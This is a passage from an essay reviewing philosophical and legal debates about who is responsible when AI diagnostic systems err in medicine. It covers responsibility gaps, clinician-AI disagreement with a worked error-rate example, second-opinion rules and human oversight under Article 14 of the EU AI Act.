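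Lang and colleagues object that the doctors in the lottery have already decided how to allocate the treatment and the machine only carries out their decision, whereas the radiologist used the system to reach his decision. They also find it strange that collaborating with the machine should leave him with all the responsibility, since collaborators normally share it. He bears it all only because nobody can blame software.

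Their objection works against the claim that the radiologist is solely responsible. It does not show that he is less responsible than he would have been without the machine, and Di Nucci's principle seems right about that. But the principle does not make him more blameworthy either. If he had worked alone, looked carefully and honestly judged the tumour to be benign, most people would have excused him. Tracing also depends on finding the right delegator. If the hospital required its staff to use the system, the managers did much of the delegating.

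### Four things nobody seems able to do

Lang and colleagues distinguish four gaps by applying the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. Doctors ordinarily have a duty to prevent mistakes, explain their diagnoses, account for the harm they cause and keep the same error from recurring. It is unclear whether they can do these things when they use a black-box system.

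An anticipatory gap concerns predicting where, when and for whom the system will err, and preventing the harm. In the radiologist's case, someone would have had to know that the system was unreliable on tumours like this one. An explanatory gap concerns telling a patient or his family how the system reached its result. Lang and colleagues cite Ryan Felder's argument that failing to do so can violate the right to informed consent, if consent includes an explanation on request. A retrospective accountability gap concerns answering for the harm afterwards, whether by apology, compensation or a change in the law. A corrective gap concerns stopping the error from recurring, which is difficult when nobody can establish why the system misread the image or instruct it to treat similar patients differently.

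They assign the anticipatory and corrective gaps to the programmers, data scientists and their companies, who are already responsible for finding bugs and updating the software. They assign the explanatory and retrospective accountability gaps to the hospital and its staff, who already obtain consent and deal with medical errors. These gaps are closer to jobs than Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four, which were kinds of responsibility, so they are easier to assign.

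Some of these jobs are possible, though. A developer cannot predict which patient the system will fail, but she can test whether it does worse on small tumours or older scanners. She can also retrain it on its mistakes, as Lang and colleagues themselves recommend. The hospital can apologise or pay compensation after a black box makes an error, so "ought implies can" does not help to decide whether it owes these things. The principle fits the explanatory gap best, and assigning that gap to the hospital does not close it. The radiologist can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it classified the tumour as benign.

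### Taking responsibility by declaring it

Lang and colleagues want these parties to take responsibility by voluntarily assuming duties for a harm they are not to blame for. They borrow this idea, called "responsibilisation", from the philosopher John Danaher, who was writing about tragic choices, in which moral demands conflict and every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator faces such a choice. Danaher describes a person who confronts it openly, accepts that the decision is hers and lives with the consequences without passing the problem to anyone else. The radiologist could not know which answer was right, but his duties did not conflict, so his choice was not tragic in this sense. Lang and colleagues extend the idea to cover this kind of uncertainty.

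Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI system by saying so, even after the harm has happened. Kiener compares this with consent and promising. A patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut him, and a person who promises to help a friend move house acquires an obligation to do so. People who make themselves answerable for harm then owe the injured person an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, continued contact and precautions against a repetition.

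Kiener's main argument adapts David Owens's account of promising. Owens thinks promises bind because people benefit from having authority over what others owe them. The person who receives a promise can insist on it or release the other from it. Kiener says injured people have a similar interest in having someone answer to them. They want an explanation, but they also want it to be owed to them, so that their injury is treated as more than an insurance claim. Being able to demand or waive that explanation gives them a say in what follows. Kiener argues that the power to take responsibility exists because it serves this interest and because those involved in the harm have an interest in being able to satisfy it.

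Kiener limits the power in two ways. Only people who took part in developing or using the system have it, since a stranger who claimed responsibility would have little to explain and might insult the victim. And they can take on answerability but not blame. He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander accept "blank check" responsibility in advance, because blame is fitting only if someone is at fault. The commander's declaration adds nothing if she is at fault, and it cannot make her blameworthy if she isn't.

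This is a problem for Lang and colleagues, who cite Kiener but give "it was my fault" as an example of taking responsibility. For a radiologist who was not at fault, that statement is false. Their model apology is better in most respects. In it, the radiologist tells the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that he did not recommend a biopsy, and that this caused grave harm. But he ends by saying that he failed in his duty as a doctor, which by their own account he did not. He could instead say that the decision was his, and that he will explain it and help the family find out what went wrong.

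### Wrong to refuse, but not blameworthy

If taking responsibility is voluntary, the radiologist, the hospital and the company might all decline. Lang and colleagues say that declining would be wrong but would not deserve blame. They use Shlomo Cohen's idea of forced supererogation. A supererogatory act is a good act beyond the call of duty, and normally a person who doesn't perform it has done nothing wrong. In Cohen's special cases, however, doing the act is especially praiseworthy, and not doing it is wrong but not blameworthy.

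Some acts are wrong but blameless. A doctor who gives a patient a drug he is allergic to harms him, but her ignorance excuses her if nobody could have discovered the allergy. A cashier who opens the safe for an armed robber is excused because refusing would be too dangerous. A hospital that refuses to answer the dead patient's family cannot plead ignorance, because by then it knows that the diagnosis was wrong, and it has full control over whether to meet them. Lang and colleagues say they have already shown that refusing to answer is blameless, but their reasons concern the misdiagnosis, and people who are blameless for a death can still deserve blame for how they behave afterwards.

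The only remaining excuse is that acting would be too great a burden. That might excuse a junior radiologist who would risk her career by speaking openly. It is much less convincing for a company that declines to study its software's errors because the work is expensive. If the company's refusal is wrong, it is probably blameworthy too, and taking responsibility is then an ordinary duty. Kiener comes close to this view when he says that taking responsibility can be obligatory if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do so.

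Lang and colleagues also have to explain why refusing is wrong. One of their reasons is that developers and hospitals knowingly chose a black box. They use Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act that culpably worsens a person's own knowledge. They say doctors are culpably ignorant of something either way, because adopting the system means losing insight into the basis of a diagnosis and rejecting it means keeping human error and bias. But if every option leaves a doctor ignorant, it seems harsh to call her ignorance culpable. If it is culpable, it does not excuse her under their own version of the knowledge condition, and the gap they started with begins to shrink.

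Their other reason, which concerns character, is more persuasive. Programmers who always say that the system just sometimes makes mistakes may become careless about the people it harms, and doctors who say the same may start to approve its results without checking them.

The arrangement may still seem unfair to the radiologist, who had to defer and must then bear the consequences. Lang and colleagues admit that this is harsh but say that sharing the burden makes it lighter. They are less convincing about lawsuits. They suggest that doctors need not worry much about an apology leading to a claim, because a more accurate tool should mean fewer errors overall, but this does not help a doctor whose patient has already died.

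### What a doctor already owes

A family should not have to depend on someone's generosity to get an answer. Kiener concedes that the gap may stay partly open if people are free to decline, and suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. Medicine arguably did this long ago. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) starts with a doctor who, working without AI, misses an early skin cancer. Whether or not she is blameworthy or negligent, she has to explain what happened, because promoting her patients' interests and protecting them from harm are, within limits, part of being their doctor.

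The same reasoning applies to the radiologist who deferred to the system. His decision to rely on it helped cause the harm, and he had a professional obligation to guard against that harm. He can answer that he used a tool more accurate than his own judgement, and that may be satisfactory. For Giubilini, a satisfactory answer clears a doctor of blame, but the doctor was still responsible in the sense of owing an answer.

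Giubilini leaves open whether there is a responsibility gap. He argues that people who deny it must be thinking of responsibility as answerability, and that people who assert it, like Lang and colleagues, have to say what more the doctor owed. If the system gave the patient the best available chance of a correct diagnosis, it is unclear what obligation the radiologist failed to meet by using it. Perhaps patients are entitled to some minimum level of accuracy, or to more of a doctor's time. But a radiologist cannot give every patient an extra half hour, so that obligation would fall on the health system and the politicians who fund it.

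Giubilini takes his two conditions for answerability, causing a harm and having had an obligation to prevent it, from later work by Kiener. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener illustrates them with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and drive away. He owes the parents an explanation because he caused the death and drivers have an obligation to guard against such accidents. As Giubilini reports Kiener's view, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no such explanation, because they had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

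On this later view, the radiologist is answerable without declaring anything, and so is everyone else who contributed to the harm, even slightly, and had an obligation to guard against it. Each is fully but not solely answerable, and Kiener now speaks of an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. This suits the case better than his earlier account because the family can demand an answer from a radiologist who would rather not give one. But when a dozen people owe an answer, each can refer the family to someone else, so a declaration is still useful because it gives the family a particular person to ask. Kiener had already suggested in 2022 that people who deny the gap could see taking responsibility as transferring it from an unclear group to one main holder.

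### The doctor as crumple zone

Professional obligations bind doctors much more clearly than software companies. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that this leaves doctors with an unjust share of the responsibility. They describe Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that read a cancer patient's medical record and ranked the possible treatments. An IBM consultant insisted that Watson made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. If the patient was harmed, the doctor would be responsible whether she had followed the advice or rejected it. Smith and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues' term "liability sink" means much the same.

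Patients may expect this arrangement. In interviews for *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, they tended to see AI systems as tools and to hold the professional responsible. One said responsibility stays with the person "holding the knife in his hands". They also expected doctors to verify the software's results.

Smith and colleagues think that a doctor often cannot do this. The company warns her that the system is imperfect and that she should check its results, but sells it as able to find things she cannot. They call this a no-win dilemma because she is at fault whether she follows bad advice or rejects good advice. Strictly speaking, though, the dilemma shows only that other people will treat her as being at fault. If she had no way of recognising the error, the knowledge condition excuses her, and it is unjust to blame her.

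They next argue that the company owes patients a duty of care because it deliberately set out to influence their treatment. It is responsible for a harmful consequence if it acted voluntarily and the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. Companies are free not to sell diagnostic software, but doctors may have less choice about using it, for instance if official guidance recommends it, the hospital has paid for it, their insurers expect them to use it and the patient asks for it. Smith and colleagues call the software's errors "foreseeably unforeseeable", since the company knows that there will be some and that doctors will sometimes act on them. Warning users discharges only some of the company's responsibility.

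Smith and colleagues use the example of a system that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so the system treated asthma as a sign of low risk. No hospital ever used it, but they imagine a doctor on a busy winter ward who follows its advice and sends an asthmatic patient home. The doctor should have known that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the company should have found the flaw, so they share the responsibility. The radiologist's share would be smaller, since he knew no comparable medical fact that would have revealed the mistake.

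The argument from foresight is stronger than an appeal to generosity. Lang and colleagues treat a careful developer as blameless and ask her to take responsibility voluntarily. Smith and colleagues argue that she has a duty from the moment she puts the system into a clinic, and that she can be at fault for neglecting it. They add that the issue matters even when the hospital pays compensation, because a lawsuit can still harm the doctor professionally and personally. They recommend that companies, doctors and hospitals agree in advance how to divide responsibility, and perhaps pay into a common insurance fund for injured patients.

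### The digital tumour board

Dividing responsibility in advance is harder when many specialists normally make the decision together. At a tumour board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to agree on a cancer patient's treatment. *Diffused responsibility*, by Hannah Bleher and Matthias Braun, considers a digital tumour board for breast cancer. A neural network trained on doctors' past decisions scores radiotherapy, drug treatment and surgery for each new patient, and lists similar earlier cases. Bleher and Braun imagine a clinician who disagrees with its recommendation to operate but follows it because it has always been right before. The patient's health makes surgery risky, and she suffers serious harm.

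This clinician is in much the same position as the radiologist, but here it is easier to see how many other people were involved. The network learned from earlier doctors' choices, so it may repeat their prejudices about, say, older or overweight patients. The law can spread responsibility to more people. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while the patient may be able to sue the doctor who treated her.

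Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility. It is the problem of many hands again, with no settled way to choose among the people involved. The danger is the "bystander effect", in which nobody in a group feels responsible enough to act. In their view, a responsibility gap results when people manage this diffusion badly, and is not an inevitable effect of AI. Good management might even divide responsibility more fairly than before.

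They suggest giving people ways to monitor and control the system, involving patients in its design, and setting up procedures for errors that cover complaints and compensation but also leave room for recognising the harm and forgiving mistakes. This is sensible, but they offer no general rule for who must answer to the injured patient, because they think it depends on the setting. A hospital could make their advice more definite by using Lang and colleagues' four jobs as a checklist. Before switching the system on, it would name the people who will look for patterns in the errors, explain the system to patients, meet the family after a death and get the fault corrected. If it failed to assign one of these jobs, it would be to blame for that, even if nobody was to blame for the misdiagnosis.

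## A doctor and an AI system disagree: the case for a human final decision

In an arrangement with a final human decision, an AI system advises and a person decides. The usual argument for it is that a hospital can name in advance someone to meet an injured patient, but that person will have little to tell the patient if nobody made the decision that harmed him.

Giving the doctor the final decision matters most when she and the AI system disagree. Suppose a man shows a dermatologist a dark spot on his back. She looks at it through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier), sees an even colour and a regular border, and judges it to be a harmless mole. An AI system classifies a photograph of the spot as melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill if doctors find it late. The system is right more often than she is. Cutting the spot out will leave a scar and may be unnecessary, but leaving it may allow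 a cancer to spread.

Official guidance tends to leave the final decision to the doctor. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, collect several examples, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that a human overseer be able to disregard a high-risk system's output. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, says that a human being must make any final decision that affects a person's life when time permits, and that the decision should be "free and informed".

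The philosophical argument for this has four steps:

1. A patient who suffers harm from a wrong decision has a claim to hear the reasons for it.
2. Only a person can answer him with reasons.
3. She can do so only if the decision was hers and she understood it.
4. Therefore, a person should make the decision, and should understand what she is deciding.

The first step is easy to defend in medicine, because explaining what went wrong is arguably part of a doctor's job. Most authors also accept the second, at least for existing systems. The third is more contentious. A hospital spokesman can report a surgeon's reasons for an operation that failed, but the patient will probably still want to hear from the surgeon. This supports the requirement that the person explaining a decision must have made it. The main difficulty is the requirement that she also understood it, because the dermatologist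 doesn't know why the system classified the spot as melanoma.

### Answering to the patient

Discussions of the responsibility gap usually ask whether the person who might be responsible had enough control and knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) also considers the person to whom she is responsible, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". He assumes, without argument, that only humans can be responsible.

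On his account, a doctor who acts on a recommendation she cannot explain fails in two ways. First, she does not understand the black box well enough to know quite what she is doing; Aristotle includes the instrument a person is using among the things she may be ignorant of. Second, she fails the patient, because he, or someone asking for him if he is too ill, can rightly ask why she did it and will get no proper answer.

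Coeckelbergh therefore values explainability (how far users can understand how a system reached a result) mainly because it helps the doctor explain things to the patient. A machine that produced its own explanations would not replace her. The system does not need to be completely transparent, because people seldom give or expect the full chain of causes behind a decision and instead pick out what the other person wants to know. It has to be transparent enough for the doctor to do this, and she has to be willing and able to imagine what her patient might ask. Coeckelbergh also recommends asking the people affected what kind of explanation they want.

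Coeckelbergh makes a good case that somebody must be able to answer to the patient, but it is less clear that this person must make every decision. A hospital's medical director could tell the man why she chose to rely on the system for all skin checks, how often it is wrong and what she did to test it. She could not tell him why the system misread his spot, but neither could a dermatologist who had simply followed it. The argument supports leaving the decision to the doctor in the room only if that doctor contributes something that the director and the system lack.

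### What only the doctor can decide

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed recent account of what a doctor contributes. It starts from the work of Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning obligations that follow from its purpose, the good of the sick person. Illness makes people dependent on someone who knows more than they do. By becoming a doctor, that person publicly promises to use their knowledge for the patient's benefit. Pellegrino called this promise the "act of profession", and software cannot make it.

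Pellegrino thought a doctor has to answer three questions in order: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that instruments have long helped with the first question and that AI systems now help with the second. The third requires practical wisdom, because the doctor has to combine medical facts with what the patient values. She is responsible for applying general knowledge to one individual, responding to him as someone who is suffering, and judging what would be right for him. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that an AI system can bear none of these responsibilities.

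In the case of the skin lesion, this argument is much stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. The man may be very old, take drugs that make him bleed easily, or dread another operation. These facts affect whether to cut the spot out, but not whether it is a melanoma. Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction is not the same as the right clinical judgement, and conclude that AI cannot be superior to clinical reasoning as a source of knowledge. That conclusion does not follow for the narrower question of whether the spot is a melanoma, because a system could be better than any dermatologist at telling melanomas from moles without information about the patient's wishes.

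They concede part of this. They say that if good evidence shows a tool reduces errors in some task, a doctor who declines to use it without justification fails in her professional responsibility. They also want clinical judgement to come first and doctors to keep their authority, with no automation forced on them. They ask for results that people can trace and explain, and for openness with patients about the use of AI. A dermatologist who accepted all of this would know that she should consult the system and that the decision remained hers, but not what to do about the spot.

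### What dermatologists say

For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma. Twelve were keen on the idea. All 17 said that the physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it, and only one thought that an AI system might be able to take responsibility some day. They did not seem to be saying this to protect their jobs. One dermatologist could hardly imagine a patient accepting a diagnosis because an AI system had produced it, and another said that patients want to talk through every little detail. Göndöcs and Dörfler point out that the doctors were guessing what patients think and had not asked them.

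One of the 17 described a disagreement much like the one over the man's spot. If the system indicated melanoma but the doctor thought it was a harmless mole, the doctor would "go for safety" and remove it. The same doctor said that AI could never make the final diagnosis. In such a case the system's result determines what happens, although a human formally decides. But even without knowing how the system works, the doctor can give the patient a good reason for the removal, which is that missing a melanoma is far worse than leaving a small scar.

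The interviews also suggest that doctors want a different kind of explanation from the one philosophers usually discuss. Many of the dermatologists accepted that it might be impossible to explain an individual result. They wanted scientific proof that the system worked and details of its design, such as who took part and whether the developers used confirmed diagnoses to improve the system.

This is weak evidence about how doctors would behave. None of the 17 had used AI with patients, and 11 worked at a private clinic where the interviewer, Göndöcs, was operational director. But it shows that some doctors regard the final decision as part of their professional duty, so they would probably not welcome a rule that took it away.

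### A track record without reasons

The main objection to the four-step argument is that a doctor who uses a black box cannot satisfy the third step. Grote and Berens (2020) raised this objection using the example of a dermatologist, and *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) develops it further.

The objection uses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence. If you see rain falling, you have first-order evidence that it is raining. If a friend tells you that it has rained, you have higher-order evidence, which is evidence that somebody else has evidence. The colour and border of the man's spot and the history he gives are first-order evidence. The system's result is higher-order evidence, and the system's success rate indicates how much weight to give that result.

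A colleague's opinion is also higher-order evidence at first, but the dermatologist can ask him for his reasons. He might show her an irregular patch she had overlooked, or she might persuade him that the pattern is common in harmless moles. She cannot have this exchange with a black box, which Herrmann and colleagues liken to a physician who makes a diagnosis and refuses to say why. Grote and Berens concluded that a doctor could be accountable for a final diagnosis without being able to evaluate it.

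Grote and Berens nevertheless thought that deferring to the system "would seem like a reasonable choice" (quoted in Pozzi and colleagues), since the developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. The dermatologist may be right to defer and still be unable to tell the man what makes his spot a melanoma.

Herrmann and colleagues think the doctor's position is even worse than this. They consider four possibilities. If the system were always right, she should follow it. If it were right less often than she is, she should trust herself. If the two were equally good, she should look again and, if she found nothing new, keep her own view. In the fourth case, which they regard as normal, the system is right more often than she is but makes different mistakes.

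Suppose the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 85%, and they disagree about a spot. The doctor can judge her own reliability in this case much better than the system's. She knows whether she is tired, whether the images look unfamiliar and whether this is a textbook case. She has also examined the patient and noticed things the system had no information about. If her diagnosis depends on them, she may have good reason to set the system's result aside. However, she has not seen the images the system learned from, so she cannot tell whether a different camera or different lighting has made this image unusual for it.

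The greatest difficulty comes from what Herrmann and colleagues call "strange errors". One image classifier labelled a dragonfly as a manhole cover with a probability of 99%, though nobody looking at the picture would have thought it a hard case. In another experiment, researchers deliberately added visual noise to a picture of a panda, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon. A change of camera or scanner can also cause errors that a doctor cannot predict.

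In two sets of experiments, however, people successfully predicted which pictures a classifier would get wrong. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that doctors could do the same. The pictures were varied and mostly showed everyday things, such as a bus in a snowstorm, so the participants already knew the right answer. But the dermatologist consults the system because she may not know what the spot is.

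Herrmann and colleagues call the doctor's situation "rationally irresolvable", which seems too strong. If she has nothing else to go on, she can use the success rates to judge which answer is more likely to be right, and she should act on that. But she also needs a way to recognise the particular cases in which the system has gone wrong. Research can help her do this. Herrmann and colleagues mention a system that classified lesions as melanoma because of marks that doctors had drawn on the skin. A dermatologist who has read about that error can check for ink before she trusts the result.

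Their most useful contribution is to separate making the final decision from bearing ultimate responsibility, which they define as responsibility for countering the system's errors. Making the decision does not automatically bring that responsibility. The dermatologist can be answerable for deciding whether to remove the spot without being culpable for missing an error she had no means of detecting. If the law or her employer still makes her ultimately responsible, it requires her to counter errors that the black box prevents her from detecting.

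Herrmann and colleagues see two possible solutions. Responsibility could shift towards manufacturers and health institutions, or developers could make their systems explainable. They do not choose one solution for every case, and call for research into which suits each use.

The distinction could also save the four-step argument. The third step could require the doctor to understand only her own decision, including how much weight she gave the system and why. She can do this even if the system is a black box, provided she knows how well it performs on lesions like this one. The patient gets less from this version, because the doctor can say how often the system is right but not how it reached its conclusion.

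### Accuracy or explanation

Alex London argued in 2019 that accuracy should take priority over explainability in medical AI. Just as trials can justify using a drug that nobody fully understands, they could justify using a black-box diagnostic system. A patient with melanoma benefits more from a correct diagnosis, even if nobody can explain it, than from a wrong one with a clear explanation.

London's comparison shows that medicine has never required a full explanation of something before using it. It is less helpful when doctor and system disagree, because a drug does not contradict the doctor's own observations. Kempt and Nagel (2021) make this point in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. If the doctor follows the system because of its record, she has chosen its diagnosis without resolving the disagreement, since neither has given a reason that would change the other's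 diagnosis. That affects the explanation she can offer later, though it doesn't make her more likely to be wrong.

Explainable AI is an attempt to avoid the choice. A common technique in medical imaging is the heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. Critics object that it shows what the system used but not why. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a heat map that highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour. This could be a strange error, like the manhole cover. It could also be a real sign of disease that no doctor has noticed before, because these systems are good at finding patterns across a whole image. Looking up similar cases in the training data would not settle the matter, since the similarity might be chance. Finding out would require a research project, which would take too long for a patient awaiting a diagnosis.

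Kempt and Nagel have a related worry about LIME, a method that summarises the features that mattered most to a result. The features may look like reasons, but the doctor has to use her own medical assumptions to make sense of them. The summary can serve as additional evidence, but she can't argue with it as she could with a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues warn that an explanation can also make people feel justified in accepting a result when they are not.

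In some settings there is no time for an explanation. Herrmann and colleagues describe a system under development that recommends where to place stitches during heart valve repair. A surgeon operating on an open chest has only minutes, and much of her skill is manual and hard to put into words. It would be odd to demand the same explanation there as for a scan that a radiologist can study and discuss.

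Explainable AI can still be useful. If a heat map highlights the pen mark beside the spot, the dermatologist has an excellent reason to disregard the result. A partial explanation may be better at exposing a bad result than at confirming a good one. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), a systematic review of the arguments for and against requiring explainability, found no clear agreement.

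### When the doctor's decision prevents errors

The rates that Herrmann and colleagues use as an illustration, 95% for the system and 85% for the doctor, can also help show when a final human decision benefits patients. If the doctor and the system each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as melanoma or not, and their errors are independent, the results are on average as follows.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
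|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 807.5 | 142.5 |
| **AI wrong** | 42.5 | 7.5 |

The doctor and the system disagree in 185 cases, and the system is right in 142.5 of these, or 77%. The doctor would make 150 errors working alone and 50 if she always deferred to the system.

Now suppose she makes the final decision. Let *h* be the share of the 42.5 cases in which she is right and keeps her answer, and *f* the share of the 142.5 cases in which she is wrong and keeps it. The number of errors is then

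50 − 42.5*h* + 142.5*f*.

Letting her decide is therefore better than always deferring to the AI system only if 42.5*h* is greater than 142.5*f*. She must be more than about 3.4 times as likely to keep her own diagnosis when she is right as when she is wrong.

If she keeps half of her right answers and a tenth of her wrong ones (*h* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1), there are 43 errors, seven fewer than with deference. If she keeps a fifth of her wrong answers (*f* = 0.2), there are 57.25 errors, more than with deference. She is still quite good at knowing when to trust herself in the second case, since she keeps her answer two and a half times as often when she is right as when she is wrong, but the system is right in so many more of their disagreements that she adds more errors than she prevents.

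Confidence does not help if she is just as confident when she is wrong. She benefits from the kind of information that Herrmann and colleagues think doctors have about themselves but lack about the system. If she knows that the system had no access to the patient's history, or that it often misreads marked skin, she can overrule it in the right cases. Training doctors on a system's typical errors may therefore do more good than just giving them the right to overrule it. Experiments on how doctors use AI advice are needed to show where real doctors fall on this scale.

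Overruling a machine can do harm. Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of such cases in medicine, so they cite a 2015 roller coaster crash that seriously injured five people at Alton Towers, an English theme park, after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They criticise guidelines that let people overrule AI but don't specify when they should.

The assumption of independent errors favours the doctor, because some lesions are probably hard for everyone. If the doctor and the system were both wrong in the same 30 cases, instead of 7.5, the system alone would be wrong in only 20 and the doctor alone in 120. She would then have to be six times as likely to keep to her own diagnosis when right as when wrong.

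The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, which the dermatologist who would go for safety plainly does not. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 spots are melanomas, and that both success rates hold for melanomas and harmless spots alike. Always deferring to the system would miss five melanomas and remove 45 harmless spots. Removing every spot that either the doctor or the system considered a melanoma would miss fewer than one melanoma, on average, but would lead to about 173 needless operations. This policy results in more than three times as many errors as deference, but many patients might prefer it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues are right that accuracy cannot settle how many scars are worth catching one early cancer, because that is a question about what should be done.

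For the diagnosis itself, the case for always giving the doctor the final decision is weaker. At *f* = 0.2, doing so would lead to about seven extra wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Those errors might be acceptable if patients could get an explanation no other way, but a doctor who defers to the AI system for good reasons can also explain what she did, so it is hard to see what would justify them.

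### A second doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a way to use the system without following it blindly or ignoring it. They look at how second opinions already work. A patient may ask for one, a doctor may consult a colleague, or the rules may require one, as in German breast cancer screening. When two doctors disagree, the one in charge has to justify her final diagnosis, and she can do so because they can exchange reasons. If the second opinion comes from a machine, she still has to justify her diagnosis, but she can't exchange reasons with it.

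Their "rule of disagreement" applies to systems that can produce their own diagnosis. If the system's diagnosis matches the doctor's, it counts as confirmation and the doctor doesn't need to do anything more. If the two conflict, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician. The dermatologist would therefore ask a colleague to look at the man's spot.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. They say that we would not allow her just to adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer bear responsibility for it. This argument is not very convincing. If the dead colleague had written that the spot was a melanoma, most patients would want her to take that seriously, and she could bear the responsibility for acting on it. The analogy does show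 why she would want to talk to somebody else before choosing.

The rule does well in the 1,000 cases if the second doctor settles every disagreement, is also right 85% of the time, and errs independently of both the first doctor and the system. The second doctor would get 27.75 of the 185 disputed cases wrong. The first doctor and the system would both be wrong in another 7.5, for a total of 35.25 errors, compared with 50 if the doctor always deferred to the system. A hospital that now gives every patient two human readers would avoid 815 second readings, while one that normally uses a single reader would need 185 more.

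But two dermatologists with similar training will often make the same mistake. Even if the second doctor never errs in a disputed case that the first got right, the rule does worse than simple deference when he repeats more than about 30% of her mistakes. It would therefore help if he examined the lesion before hearing either opinion.

A second opinion also takes time. A patient with a suspicious mole can usually wait a few days, but Pozzi and colleagues describe a patient who cannot. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding arrives at an emergency department with a small blood clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full course of blood-thinning drugs, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient without them. Treatment works only if it starts promptly, so waiting for another physician could do harm. The second physician might also suggest a third option, which would leave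 the first doctor with three opinions to reconcile instead of two.

A more general weakness is that the rule ignores cases in which the doctor and the system agree. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement and disagreement should carry the same burden of proof. The doctor and the system may agree for different reasons, and both may be wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 7.5 of 1,000 cases, but if both misdiagnose the same 30 lesions, 30 patients receive a wrong diagnosis and nobody looks again. The system's agreement may even make the doctor more confident, an effect known as false confirmation.

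The dermatologist can also avoid a disagreement by changing her diagnosis to match the system's. In a post on their journal's blog, Kempt and Nagel suggest addressing this by relying on doctors' professional ethics or on a system that only reacts to what the doctor has proposed. The technical remedy seems more dependable. If the dermatologist had to record her own opinion before seeing the system's result, the hospital would at least know how often she and the system disagreed.

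The rule is most useful for turning a bare result into something doctors can discuss. If the second dermatologist agrees with the system, he can point to the patch of uneven colour that persuades him, and his colleague can explain the decision to the patient in those terms. Pozzi and colleagues would go further and treat a disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence, without following one standard procedure in every case. For the spot on the man's back, that could mean removing it and sending it to a pathologist, whose findings would be better evidence than anyone's opinion of its appearance. A biopsy of a nodule deep in the lung is riskier, so a second doctor who can explain what he sees is more valuable in that case.

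## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

In the European Union, the question of who should make the final decision is now partly a legal one. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets safety rules for AI systems, and Article 14 requires human oversight of those classed as high-risk. A person must monitor the system and be able to disregard, correct or stop it, but does not necessarily have to make each decision.

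### How diagnostic software becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the kind of product it is. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. Annex I lists existing product safety laws, including medical device law, which is how most diagnostic software comes under the Act. Such software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires an independent assessor (a "notified body") to approve it before sale.

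Device law divides products into classes I, IIa, IIb and III in order of increasing risk, and software that informs diagnostic decisions normally belongs in IIa or above. A table from official EU guidance, reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists every AI device in those higher classes as high-risk. Another firm, Bird & Bird, says most medical AI falls into them. A lawyer quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, gives the example of software that analyses scans to flag or diagnose disease. A nodule detector is therefore almost certainly high-risk, even if it only advises a radiologist.

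In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health. This helps the maker of a nodule detector little, because software that is itself a medical device can be high-risk without being a safety component.

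### What the manufacturer must make possible

Article 14 places its duties on the provider, defined as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For diagnostic software, this is usually the manufacturer.

In the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while they use it. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose a manufacturer sells a tool as a second reader and tells radiologists to look at the film first. Some will look at the software's result first when they are tired. The Act's definition of misuse covers foreseeable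 human behaviour, so the manufacturer probably has to plan for this.

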